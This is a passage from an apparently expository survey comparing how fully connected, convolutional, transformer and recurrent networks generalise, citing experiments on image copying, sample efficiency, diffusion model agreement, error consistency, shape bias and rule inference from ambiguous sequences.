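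A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values. A fully connected layer that turns it into another image of the same size has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. If each output pixel depends only on a window of 5 by 5 pixels, the layer has at most 784 × 25 = 19,600 weights. If all windows also share the same weights, the layer has 25.

In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) write a small convolution as a fully connected layer. A filter of 2 by 2 weights fits into an image of two rows and three columns at two positions, so the layer has the weights (f₁, f₂, 0, f₃, f₄, 0) for the first output and (0, f₁, f₂, 0, f₃, f₄) for the second. In a fully connected network all twelve weights are free, while the convolution fixes four at zero and uses each of the four filter weights twice. Applying one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image makes no difference to a fully connected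 network, but it severely harms a convolutional one.

### Copying from a single image

A bias towards simplicity does not determine which of two simple functions a network learns. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reproduce their input, using a single training example, a handwritten 7 from MNIST. One simple function that fits this example copies any input, and another outputs the 7 for any input. Zhang and colleagues made sure that every type of network they studied could express copying, then tested the trained networks on other digits, pictures of clothing and artificial patterns to see what each had learned.

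An FCN with one layer and no activation function learned neither. It multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W, and for the training image x̂ the gradient of its squared error is (W − I)x̂x̂ᵀ, where I is the matrix that copies its input. Every update therefore changes W only in how it responds to the direction of x̂. Zhang and colleagues prove that training ends with

f(x) = Π∥(x) + R Π⊥(x),

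where Π∥(x) is the part of x that is parallel to the training image, Π⊥(x) is the part at right angles to it, and R is the matrix of random starting weights. The network copies the first part correctly and multiplies the second by random numbers. If the whole input is orthogonal to the training image, the output is pure noise.

For example, suppose the training image has two pixels, (1, 0). Training sets the first column of W to (1, 0), but the second column never changes because it multiplies a pixel that is always zero. If that column started as (0.3, −0.8), the trained network maps (0, 1) to (0.3, −0.8).

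Deeper FCNs behaved differently, and with six layers they tended to output the 7 whatever the input. So did deep networks without activation functions, which can express exactly the same functions as the one-layer network if no hidden layer is too narrow. Depth mattered more than the number of weights. A linear network with one wide hidden layer and 3.2 million weights stayed closer to the one-layer result than one with three narrower hidden layers and 2.5 million weights.

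CNNs with up to about five layers learned to copy fairly accurately from the one image, apart from some errors at the edges. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues put the limit at ten layers. A single convolutional layer can learn to copy from one image because each of the 784 output pixels gives an equation for the same 25 weights. If the windows of the training image are varied enough to span all 25 dimensions, only the copying filter satisfies every equation. A one-layer FCN has 614,656 weights but only the same 784 equations to determine them. However, a five-layer CNN with 1,024 channels (filters per layer) has 78.7 million weights and still learned to copy, so the small number of weights isn't the whole explanation.

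Adding more layers reversed the result. CNNs of intermediate depth picked out edges, and a CNN with 20 layers produced the training image for every input. The filters, number of channels, training image and optimiser were the same as in the shallow CNNs, so depth alone caused the change. The 20-layer CNN behaved more like a deep FCN than like a shallow CNN. CNNs are therefore too broad a category to be a universality class for behaviour, at least when data are this scarce.

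The behaviour of untrained networks may explain why depth has this effect. Random convolutions blur the input, and its shape is no longer visible after about eight layers. In a seven-layer CNN, enough of the input reaches the output for training to build on, but in the 20-layer CNN it doesn't, and the last several layers produce a 7 without information from the input. They seem to start from the borders of the image, where the padding reveals position despite the shared weights. Zhang and colleagues also considered whether the lower layers received too little gradient to learn. Those layers changed less in deep networks, but they still changed, and FCNs began to favour the constant output at depths where the gradient was large enough to learn from.

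Filter size had a similar effect. As the filters of a five-layer CNN grew from 5 by 5 to 57 by 57, the copies became blurred. The largest filters, which cover the whole image from any position, strongly biased the network towards the constant output. These networks still share their weights across positions, so locality is necessary for copying here.

The main pattern persisted in two further runs, so it is larger than the variation between seeds. It also persisted with other digits as the training example and with colour photographs from CIFAR-10. However, it depends on the learning rule. Changing the starting distribution or the optimiser gave CNNs markedly different outputs on the test images, even though all the CNNs fitted the training image. Adding residual connections to FCNs pushed them strongly towards copying.

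Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with all 60,000 MNIST training images, a less extreme case than a single example. A constant output no longer fits the training data, and even the deepest CNN, with 24 layers, learned to copy its input. A 20-layer CNN, a ten-layer FCN and a one-layer FCN all reproduced new digits and blends of digits well, but only the CNN gave a reasonable copy of patterns that did not resemble digits. The formula above explains why the one-layer FCN failed. Handwritten digits never reach the corners of the frame, for example, so even 60,000 of them leave some directions in the space of images unexplored, and the network keeps its random starting weights in those directions. This is the clearest support for Skalse's claim about FCNs and CNNs, because the networks' outputs agree in distribution and visibly differ out of distribution.

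### Why an FCN needs more examples

The noise that a one-layer FCN produces for orthogonal inputs results from a limit that applies to FCNs of any depth. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020), Li, Zhang and Arora construct a task for which the number of examples an FCN needs grows with the square of the input dimension, while a CNN needs a constant number. Since an FCN can imitate a CNN, the proof has to depend on how the FCN is trained.

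A rotation here means any transformation, including a reflection, that mixes the pixel values into new coordinates and preserves all lengths and angles. Suppose two people train the same fully connected network (FCN), but the second has applied one rotation to every training and test input. If the second person's first-layer weights begin as a correspondingly rotated version of the first person's, the two networks compute the same outputs, and each step of gradient descent preserves this match. Random starting weights from a normal distribution are just as likely as their rotated versions, so over many seeds both people get the same distribution of predictions. Because rotating the inputs doesn't change this distribution, training cannot make use of the pixels' particular arrangement.

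A simple task shows how many more examples a learner can need if rotating all the inputs together doesn't change its predictions. Each input has d entries, all zero except one, which is either 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that entry. After fewer than d/2 examples, the next input has at least a one-half chance of having its non-zero entry in a new position, which makes it orthogonal to all the training inputs. The learner can use only the inputs' lengths and the angles between them, which are the same whether the new entry is 1 or −1, so it is right half the time on such inputs. Its overall error is therefore at least 1/4. A convolution with a filter one entry wide, followed by a sum over positions, needs only one example, because it uses the same weight at every position and one example is enough to learn that weight's sign.

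In the main theorem, each input is a list of 2d independent, normally distributed numbers. The label records whether the sum of squares in the first half exceeds the sum of squares in the second half. Rotating the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, so a learner unaffected by rotation needs the same number of examples for every rotated version of the task, and only the labels distinguish one version from another. The proof uses a family of versions indexed by the rotations of d-dimensional space, which have d(d − 1)/2 independent angles. At a fixed accuracy, the number of clearly different functions in this family grows exponentially with the number of angles. Each label provides at most one bit, so identifying the right function takes a number of labels proportional to d². For inputs the size of a 28 by 28 image, d is 392 and there are 76,636 angles.

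The CNN in the proof has two layers, which square the filtered values, add them up separately over the two halves, and combine the two sums. It has only a few parameters to learn, however large the dimension d is. The number of examples it needs depends on the target error and the required probability of success, but not on d. This CNN already has the task's division into halves built in, so the theorem shows how many examples a well-matched architecture can save, but does not show that CNNs need fewer examples on every problem.

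The lower bound holds for FCNs of any depth and width, with any activation function. It assumes that the first layer's weights start as independent, normally distributed values and that the optimiser is SGD, with or without momentum or a penalty on the squared weights. The theorem doesn't cover Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, because Adam is unaffected only by reordering the inputs. For such methods, Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap on another task. In a row of d pixels, two are white and the rest are black, and the network must classify whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Any learner unaffected by reordering needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to 1/4. A suitable CNN can solve the task perfectly with 95 per cent probability after seven examples.

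Li and colleagues also tested whether normally distributed inputs were essential. They trained networks on random noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs to decide whether an image's first colour channel has a larger sum of squares than its second. CNNs with ten channels per hidden layer consistently beat FCNs with thousands of hidden units on both kinds of image.

These results don't show whether the advantage of CNNs comes from local connections, weight sharing or both. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) proves that locally connected networks can also learn to find a short pattern somewhere in the input, so weight sharing is not needed for that result. Weight sharing can help on other tasks. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024) proves that CNNs can learn one such task from fewer examples than locally connected networks,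 which in turn need fewer than FCNs.

### How far data and scale close the gap

The inputs in Li and colleagues' main theorem are spread equally in every direction, so they contain no information about which pixels are neighbours. Photographs do contain this information, and data augmentation (training on mirrored, shifted or cropped copies of each picture) adds more, because it depends on where the pixels are and so breaks the symmetry under rotation. An FCN might therefore learn from data the spatial structure that is built into a CNN.

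To test how far this goes, Bachmann and colleagues trained FCNs on small data sets and compared them with ResNet18, a standard CNN with 18 layers. They then trained FCNs on ImageNet21k, which has about 12 million photographs in 11,000 classes, and adjusted them to each smaller task. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet here is the usual benchmark with 1,000 classes. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

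| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, small data set only, no augmentation | 58.1 | 30.5 | 8.7 |
| FCN, small data set only, with augmentation | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| FCN, first trained on 12 million images, with augmentation | 94.2 | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| The same, averaged over 100 crops of each test image | 95.5 | 82.6 | 51.5 |
| ResNet18, small data set only, with augmentation | 93.2 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

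The large FCN matched the CNN on the two CIFAR datasets, but the comparison is uneven because only the FCN had millions of additional training images. On ImageNet, the FCN stayed far behind. Resolution may explain part of that gap, because Bachmann and colleagues shrank the FCN's images to 64 by 64 pixels and left the CNN's at full size.

Much of the improvement came from augmentation. An FCN pretrained on the 12 million images without augmentation reached only 69.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, less than an FCN trained with augmentation on CIFAR-10 alone. Augmentation also made the weights visibly more localised. FCNs still differed from CNNs in other ways. They did better with large batches (many examples per update), whereas researchers have struggled to keep large batches from harming the accuracy of CNNs. FCNs also make best use of extra computing power when most of it goes into training on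 more data. The fitted trends imply that with 100 times the compute, an FCN should have about five times as many weights and train on 20 times as many examples. For a transformer, it is best to increase each about tenfold.

An FCN can also develop something like convolutional filters by itself. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained FCNs with one hidden layer to tell apart two classes of artificial images, one with finer texture than the other. They made the images by generating smooth random patterns and pushing the values towards two extremes, which produced sharp edges. A network with 100 hidden units classified over 98 per cent of the images correctly. After training, about half of the units had large weights in only one small region of the image. In larger networks, these regions together covered the whole image. The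 weights were similar from region to region and closely resembled the filters of a CNN trained on the same task.

As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt used images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels but without sharp edges. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the weights formed waves across the entire image instead of localised units. In a simplified model with one unit, they traced the difference to the images' fourth-order statistics, which describe relations among four pixels that pairwise correlations do not determine. When they removed these statistics from the equation for the weights, the localisation disappeared. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) continues this work on how localised units form.

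The FCN and CNN learned similar representations, at least in the first layer, but this took favourable data and a great many examples. For the comparison with CNN filters, Ingrosso and Goldt used ten million examples of only 100 pixels each. They note that FCNs do not develop this structure in ordinary image classification unless researchers modify the training. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) describes one such modification, which drives many of an FCN's weights to zero during training. This makes the network more like a CNN and considerably narrows the gap in accuracy on CIFAR-10.

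d'Ascoli and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by removing the restrictions from a CNN during training. They trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, and at various times rewrote it as an FCN that computed exactly the same function. From then on, every weight was free to change. The CNN reached about 72 per cent accuracy, and an ordinary FCN of the same size as the converted ones reached between 55 and 58 per cent. Converting the CNN before any training gave about 62.5 per cent. When the conversion came after about 20 passes through the data, the resulting FCN did slightly better than the CNN that had kept its restrictions throughout.

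The converted networks stayed mostly local. The weights that locality would have forbidden never accounted for more than 8 per cent of the norm of the weights, compared with about 97 per cent in an ordinary FCN. In the first layer of networks converted after some training, these extra weights formed sharp silhouettes of objects. The extra weights were useless alone but could improve accuracy in combination with the local filters. Good solutions therefore exist for an FCN, and SGD stays near them if it starts there, but it ends up elsewhere from the usual random start. Since the converted and the ordinary FCN have the same architecture, part of the advantage attributed to CNNs comes from where training begins. d'Ascoli and colleagues admit that it is unclear which learning rate would make the comparison fair, but they found the same pattern with Adam and with a larger CNN on CIFAR-100.

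### Accuracy and behaviour

So far, fully connected and convolutional networks have converged mainly in accuracy, and only on some tasks. On CIFAR-10, the best fully connected network in the table misclassifies 4.5 per cent of the test images, and ResNet18 misclassifies 6.8 per cent. If they never misclassified the same image, they would disagree on 11.3 per cent of the images. Bachmann and colleagues did not report how many errors the two networks had in common.

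They found one sign that the networks still behaved differently. Averaging over many crops raised the FCN's accuracy by about eight points on ImageNet but by only about one on CIFAR-10, where objects usually sit in the centre. They conclude that FCNs have trouble locating the object. The lack of weight sharing would explain this, since an FCN has to learn separately what an object looks like in each position.

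*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) offers better evidence for convergence, because it compares the predictions themselves. During training, the predictions of networks with many architectures, sizes and optimisers stayed close to the same surface, which has few dimensions, although the space of possible predictions has millions. This is a form of universality in behaviour. But architecture again mattered more than most other details of training. Networks with different architectures took distinguishable paths along the surface, while changing the optimiser or regularisation (measures against overfitting) made little difference to the path.

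The copying experiment with 60,000 digits is still the most direct test of whether FCNs and CNNs converge on the same behaviour out of distribution, and in that experiment they did not. Nobody seems to have repeated it with FCNs trained on millions of varied and augmented images. Such an FCN would probably copy far more kinds of picture, because its training images would vary along directions in input space that digits leave empty. Its agreement with a CNN would still depend on what those images covered, whereas a CNN applies the same filters everywhere in any image, including kinds it was not trained on.

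## Convolutional networks and transformers on images

A vision transformer has less built-in spatial structure than a CNN, but more than an FCN. It cuts an image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and processes them much as a language model processes words. Attention connects all the patches from the first layer on, so the architecture doesn't favor nearby patches over distant ones. Like a CNN, however, it applies the same weights everywhere in the image.

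### Accuracy with similar data and compute

*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) found little evidence that vision transformers make better use of very large data sets than CNNs. Most researchers had concluded that transformers had this advantage after they overtook CNNs on the main image benchmarks in the early 2020s. But many studies had compared transformers with the original ResNet, an old CNN, and the strongest transformers had been trained with far more compute.

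Smith and colleagues trained NFNets, a family of pure CNNs, on about four billion labelled images and then trained them further on ImageNet. The table compares their largest network with three transformers. Compute is measured in hours on one core of a TPU-v4, a Google chip.

| Network | Type | Compute before ImageNet (core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | CNN | 110,000 | 90.3% |
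| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The extra training data made a much larger difference than the architecture. Without it, the best NFNet had reached only 86.8 per cent. The match is approximate because the transformers' accuracies come from other publications, the transformers were trained on a smaller version of the same image collection, and the NFNets were optimised for this chip.

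In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of the training recipe from that of the architecture. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 with a recipe close to a transformer's raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1 to 78.8 per cent with no change to the network. They then modernised the design step by step. The largest of the resulting CNNs, called ConvNeXts, reached 87.8 per cent, and the family outperformed Swin transformers at detecting objects and labelling each pixel of a scene.

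Swin, a transformer, restricts attention to local windows, which brings back some of the locality of a CNN. ConvNeXt is a CNN, but Liu and colleagues took several of its features, such as larger filters, from transformers. Their comparison shows that attention is unnecessary for high accuracy on images, but not that any CNN would match any transformer.

### Two networks, one starting noise

Diffusion models allow a much closer comparison, because researchers can give two networks the same input and compare their outputs. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture x, and the network D tries to recover x from the noisy version y. Training minimises the average of ‖D(y) − x‖². The best possible output is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced y, weighted by their probability given y.

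At each step of generation, a procedure called the sampler moves the picture a little towards the network's output and lowers the noise level. If the sampler adds no randomness of its own, the starting noise fully determines the final picture.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave the same 10,000 noise samples to different diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, including both U-Nets and transformers. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two images generated from the same noise had a similarity above 0.6, as measured by a network built to detect copied images. Among seven models that also differed in their training methods and samplers, the least similar pair exceeded 0.6 for 70 per cent of the noise samples. Generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders did not show such agreement.

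The usual description, "nearly identical", is a little generous for a pair that fails the test three times in ten. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on 50,000 pictures generated by another model of the same architecture, which is close to a baseline of two seeds of one architecture. This pair passed for 80 per cent of the noise samples, so changing the architecture seems to reduce agreement only slightly. In the full set of comparisons, similar architectures also agreed more often than dissimilar ones.

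The agreement depends on the amount of training data, and with very little data it has a trivial cause. For a finite training set x₁, …, x_N and noise with standard deviation σ, the best denoiser is

D(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

As σ shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the training picture nearest to y, so the process ends at a copy of that picture. Large networks trained on few pictures come close to this formula, and agree because they have all memorised the same set. As the set grows, they can no longer memorise it and the agreement falls. With still more data, they agree again, but on pictures that aren't in the training set. The amount of data this takes depends on the size of the network.

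Agreement on new pictures is the more interesting kind, because copying the training pictures would still give the lowest training error. All the networks miss this optimum in much the same way.

### What the agreement comes from

Much of the similarity between what convolutional networks and transformers learn from images comes from simple statistics of the data. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) split small face photographs into two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 and trained a U-Net and a transformer on each. All four networks generated similar faces when given the same noise. Faces generated by networks trained on different sets resembled each other more than they resembled the closest training pictures, which rules out memorisation.

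A formula without any neural network predicted much of the result. It uses only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the training pictures, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. If generation starts from noise y with standard deviation s, the predicted picture is

μ + Σ^(1/2) (Σ + s²I)^(−1/2) (y − μ).

The formula rescales the noise to the spread of the data in each direction. It multiplies the noise by √(λ/(λ + s²)) along a direction in which the pictures have variance λ. If s is 100 and λ is 25, a noise value of 100 above the mean, which is one standard deviation of the noise, becomes about 5, which is one standard deviation of the pictures. Both halves had almost the same mean and covariance, so the formula gave almost the same picture for both.

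Wang and colleagues then divided the data so that the two parts differed in mean or variance, and the networks agreed much less. This is evidence that the data helps cause the agreement. However, pictures closer to the formula's prediction were only slightly more consistent across the halves (a correlation of 0.24), and deep networks also use statistics that the formula ignores.

Architecture explains the rest, at least for CNNs. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derived the best denoiser that has both locality and translation equivariance. Weight sharing produces translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. The solution resembles the memorising formula above, but uses small patches instead of whole pictures. Each pixel moves towards a weighted average of the central pixels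 of all training patches, with more weight on patches that better match the pixel's surroundings. The finished picture is a mosaic of patches from different training images.

In the simplest example, the training set has two pictures, one all black and one all white. An unconstrained denoiser can generate only these two. A local denoiser with windows of 3 by 3 pixels can generate any black and white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the window centred on it. It can therefore generate vertical stripes two pixels wide, where six of the nine pixels in each window share the central pixel's colour, but not stripes one pixel wide, where only three do. The number of pictures it can generate grows exponentially with their size.

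Kamb and Ganguli fitted the size of the window at each noise level to trained ResNets and U-Nets. The theory then predicted individual pictures from their starting noise, with a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96 on four data sets (1 is a perfect prediction). It also reproduces typical mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg however many legs are elsewhere.

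Even these two convolutional designs differed on faces. The U-Net can use the whole image to determine each pixel's position, whereas the ResNet's window covers at most 17 pixels of an image 32 pixels wide. The U-Net produced better-structured faces, and a version of the theory without translation equivariance predicted them better.

Transformers don't have such windows. For a U-Net with added attention layers, the theory's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the memorising formula. This network often produced a coherent object where the theory predicted an incoherent mosaic. The theory explains part of what a network with attention does, but it doesn't explain why pure transformers agree with U-Nets. If transformers also tend towards local solutions, they probably learn this from the data, like the fully connected networks of Ingrosso and Goldt described in the previous section.

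### Scarce data and unfamiliar inputs

When training data is scarce, small changes to an architecture can greatly change what a network generates. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and gave them the same starting noise. A U-Net shrinks the image in several pooling steps and then enlarges it. The standard version, with three pooling steps, generated new and fairly realistic faces. With four steps the network mostly copied its training pictures, and with two it produced distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels blurred the pictures. Circular padding, which treats opposite edges of the image as neighbours, made the network ignore where in the frame a feature belongs.

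Levine and Weiss conclude that neither data statistics nor locality alone can explain the output, since the data were the same throughout and several variants had the same window. But they used very few pictures, and some of the differences between variants would probably shrink with more. The network that copied its training pictures, for example, could do so because there were only 1,000.

More data can't remove every difference between architectures. A purely convolutional network with circular padding has no information about position, however many examples it gets, and Kamb and Ganguli's circularly padded networks drew textures rather than digits when trained on MNIST. Levine and Weiss also prove that a linear denoiser generates a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data, so it would generate the same distribution from two data sets with very different shapes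 if their means and covariances matched. Architectures converge with more data only if they are flexible enough to represent what the data determine.

The similarity between U-Net and transformer results also fell notably when Zhang and colleagues used the trained models for inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of a picture. Models with the same architecture still produced similar results.

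Zhang and colleagues suggest two possible causes but did not test which is right. Inpainting may give the networks inputs unlike those in their training data, and the architectures may behave differently on such inputs. Alternatively, the cause may be the inpainting method's use of derivatives. At each step, the method uses the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input to adjust the picture to fit its visible part. Two functions can be close while their derivatives are far apart. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Under either explanation, two architectures that closely agreed in ordinary generation disagreed in a new use, which is the kind of difference Skalse had in mind.

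### Shared paths during training

Classifiers of different architectures also resemble each other while they learn. For each image in CIFAR-10, a classifier assigns probabilities to ten classes. These add up to 1, so nine numbers describe them, and 450,000 numbers describe the predictions for all 50,000 training images. The network's predictions at any moment in training are therefore a point in a 450,000-dimensional space. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* reports that the training paths of networks with six architectures lie on the same low-dimensional surface in this space. Larger networks followed much the same paths as smaller ones, but moved along them faster.

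Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because all networks that start out giving each class about the same probability and end up fitting every label have roughly the same start and end points. They could still take very different paths between those points, so it is informative that their paths are similar.

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that networks learned examples in a similar order on many image benchmarks and one text benchmark. The order was most similar among networks with the same architecture. Networks with different architectures began with the same examples, and the more powerful network then learned additional ones. In control experiments, the shared order disappeared on some artificial data sets, and some other learning methods learned the real data in a different order. These results suggest that the order depends on both the networks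 and the data.

A possible explanation is that a flexible network behaves during training almost like an arbitrary smooth function. *When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) used this assumption to derive equations for how a network learns to separate two similar examples. The architecture affects the equations only through effective learning rates fitted to each network. With two fitted constants, the equations matched the learning curves of several deep networks with different connections and activation functions. The theory predicts that the final distance between the two examples inside the network depends on how far apart their inputs and their target outputs are, and also on the random starting weights if those are large. The clearest tests used only two training examples, so the theory is a plausible explanation for shared learning curves but has not been shown to explain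 them in large networks.

### Do they make the same mistakes?

To measure how far the errors of two models overlap, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency. The observed agreement is the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong. The expected agreement is what their accuracies would produce if their errors were independent. Error consistency is then

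κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models are each 90 per cent accurate. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent of the images and both wrong on 1 per cent, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If the observed agreement is 0.91, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Out of 1,000 images, each model misclassifies 100, and 55 of these are the same images, compared with 10 if the errors were independent. A κ of 1 would mean that the models fail on exactly the same images, although they might still give different wrong answers.

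Geirhos and colleagues found that CNNs with different architectures made very similar errors, but that the consistency between their errors and those of humans was little above chance. A larger follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), also included vision transformers. Most models again made errors similar to each other's, even with very different training objectives. Their agreement with humans often improved when the training set was ten to a thousand times larger.

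Differences between the architectures are still measurable. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) found that vision transformers' errors were more consistent with human errors than CNNs' errors were. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compared models with similar ImageNet accuracy and compute, and found that they differed in the types of mistakes they made, how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and how they responded to transformed images. However, these are differences between finished models, and a κ between a CNN and a transformer is weak evidence about the effect of architecture unless it is compared with the κ between two seeds of each.

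### Shape, texture and robustness

A well-known test of out-of-distribution behaviour uses pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with elephant skin. A model's shape bias is the percentage of its answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured a shape bias of about 22 per cent for a ResNet-50, while humans nearly always chose the shape. They then trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet in which the style of random paintings replaced the original textures, and its shape bias rose to 81 per cent.

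Tuli and colleagues found that vision transformers had a higher shape bias than CNNs. But the jump from 22 to 81 per cent took place within one architecture, so differences in training can easily hide an effect of architecture or be mistaken for one. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared the possible causes directly. Architecture and training objective had small effects, and data augmentation had a much larger one. Milder cropping combined with colour distortion, noise and blur made networks classify most of the conflicting pictures by shape.

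More recent measurements cast doubt on the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) removed shape, texture or colour from pictures instead of setting them against each other, and measured how much accuracy fell. By this measure, CNNs rely mainly on local shapes. ConvNeXts, vision transformers and networks trained with modern methods rely on them considerably less. The contrast between texture-biased CNNs and shape-biased transformers is therefore too simple, and a modern CNN can behave more like a transformer than like an older CNN.

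Research on robustness followed a similar pattern. Early studies reported that transformers withstand disturbed inputs better than CNNs, but they compared networks of different sizes with different training recipes. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) matched both in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* Once the CNNs used the transformers' recipe, the transformers no longer had an advantage against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause an error. The transformers still did better on images from sources other than the training data, and after further experiments the researchers attributed most of this lead to the architecture.

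That finding supports Skalse, but the cause may be a part of the architecture other than attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), by Wang, Bai and colleagues, describes pure CNNs that match or exceed transformers in robustness when they cut the input into patches, use larger filters, and have fewer activation and normalisation layers. Architecture does influence out-of-distribution behaviour here, but the networks that behave alike don't divide neatly into CNNs and transformers.

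### Which of several cues a network learns

In all these tests, the training data may favour one cue, because texture could predict ImageNet labels better than shape does. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2022) removed this possibility in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by training an FCN, a CNN and a vision transformer on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation each identified the class perfectly. For instance, all red figures might be squares, so a network could learn either "red" or "square". They then tested each network on pictures in which the cues indicated different classes, to see which cue it had learned.

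All three architectures strongly preferred colour. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, networks preferred ethnicity. Since every cue fitted the training data perfectly, these preferences come from inductive bias, and the three architectures share them. This is stronger evidence for universality than equal accuracy, because the training data did not determine which cue the networks would use.

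Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for colour in the same terms as Louis's group. More weight settings rely on colour than on orientation, and colour has a shorter description. If far more weight settings rely on one cue than on the others, networks of almost any common architecture will learn to use that cue. When two cues are closer in complexity, the details of the network can determine which one it uses, as in Teney and colleagues' experiment with digits and bands of colour.

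## Which rule LSTMs, CNNs and transformers infer from ambiguous data

Different architectures shared a preference for colour in pictures, but on sequences of symbols they often learn different rules from the same examples. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) introduce the problem in *What they do when in doubt* by asking what f(4) is if f(3) = 6. The answer is 6 if f is constant, 7 if it adds three and 8 if it doubles its input. They train networks on examples that fit several rules, then check which rule the outputs follow on new inputs. The one-image copying experiment inspired this approach, which also uses very few examples.

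### Four ambiguous tasks

Each network has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output one symbol at a time. Kharitonov and Chaabouni gave each part one layer, using the same type for both: LSTM, convolutional or transformer. They also tested LSTMs with attention, which lets the decoder look back at every step of the encoder. They trained each kind of network with 100 seeds.

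In the counting task, the only training example maps 40 a's to 40 b's. Given 45 a's, a network that counts writes 45 b's, and one that has memorised the output writes 40. In the arithmetic task, the example maps 20 a's to 40 b's. Given 22 a's, a network that doubles writes 44 b's, one that adds twenty writes 42, and one that has memorised the output writes 40.

The nested task has four training examples. The string aaaabaaaa maps to b, aaaaaaaaa maps to a, and the other two swap the letters. A hierarchical rule outputs the middle symbol, while a linear rule outputs the fifth. On the shorter string aabaa, the hierarchical rule gives b and the linear rule gives a.

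The last task has 40 input symbols, each with its own output symbol. When "thrice" precedes an input symbol, the network has to write the output symbol three times. Training covers all 40 symbols alone and 36 of them with "thrice". When "thrice" precedes one of the other four, a compositional network writes the output symbol three times and a memorising one writes it once.

The table gives the percentage of seeds that followed a rule perfectly on all test inputs.

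| Task | LSTM | LSTM with attention | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 a's to 40 b's | counts, 100% | counts, 99% | memorises, 98% | memorises, 97% |
| 20 a's to 40 b's | doubles, 94% | doubles, 98% | memorises, 100% | memorises, 100% |
| Nested strings | middle symbol, 5% | middle symbol, 30% | fifth symbol, 100% | middle symbol, 69% |
| "Thrice", 36 examples | neither rule | neither rule | compositional, 75% | memorises, 82% |

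Changing the architecture affects what the networks learn far more than changing the random seed does. All the LSTMs without attention learned to count from one example, and no CNN or transformer did. So universality does not hold for behaviour on these tasks, and the LSTMs and transformers differ as Skalse expected.

It is less clear which part of each architecture is responsible. The CNN learns a separate vector for every position, whereas the transformer marks positions with fixed wave patterns. During training on the nested task, the answer is always at the fifth position, so the CNN's learned position vectors, rather than convolution, might lead it to the linear rule.

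The rule that LSTMs infer also depends on the length of the example. After seeing 10 a's mapped to 10 b's, no LSTMs counted perfectly. Among those without attention, 7 per cent did so when the example had 20 of each letter, and 97 per cent when it had 30. In the arithmetic task, 95 per cent of them added ten after an example with 10 a's and 20 b's, but most doubled the number of a's after longer examples. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that the LSTMs switch to multiplication to avoid adding very large numbers. CNNs and transformers memorised at every length.

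### Description length as a measure of bias

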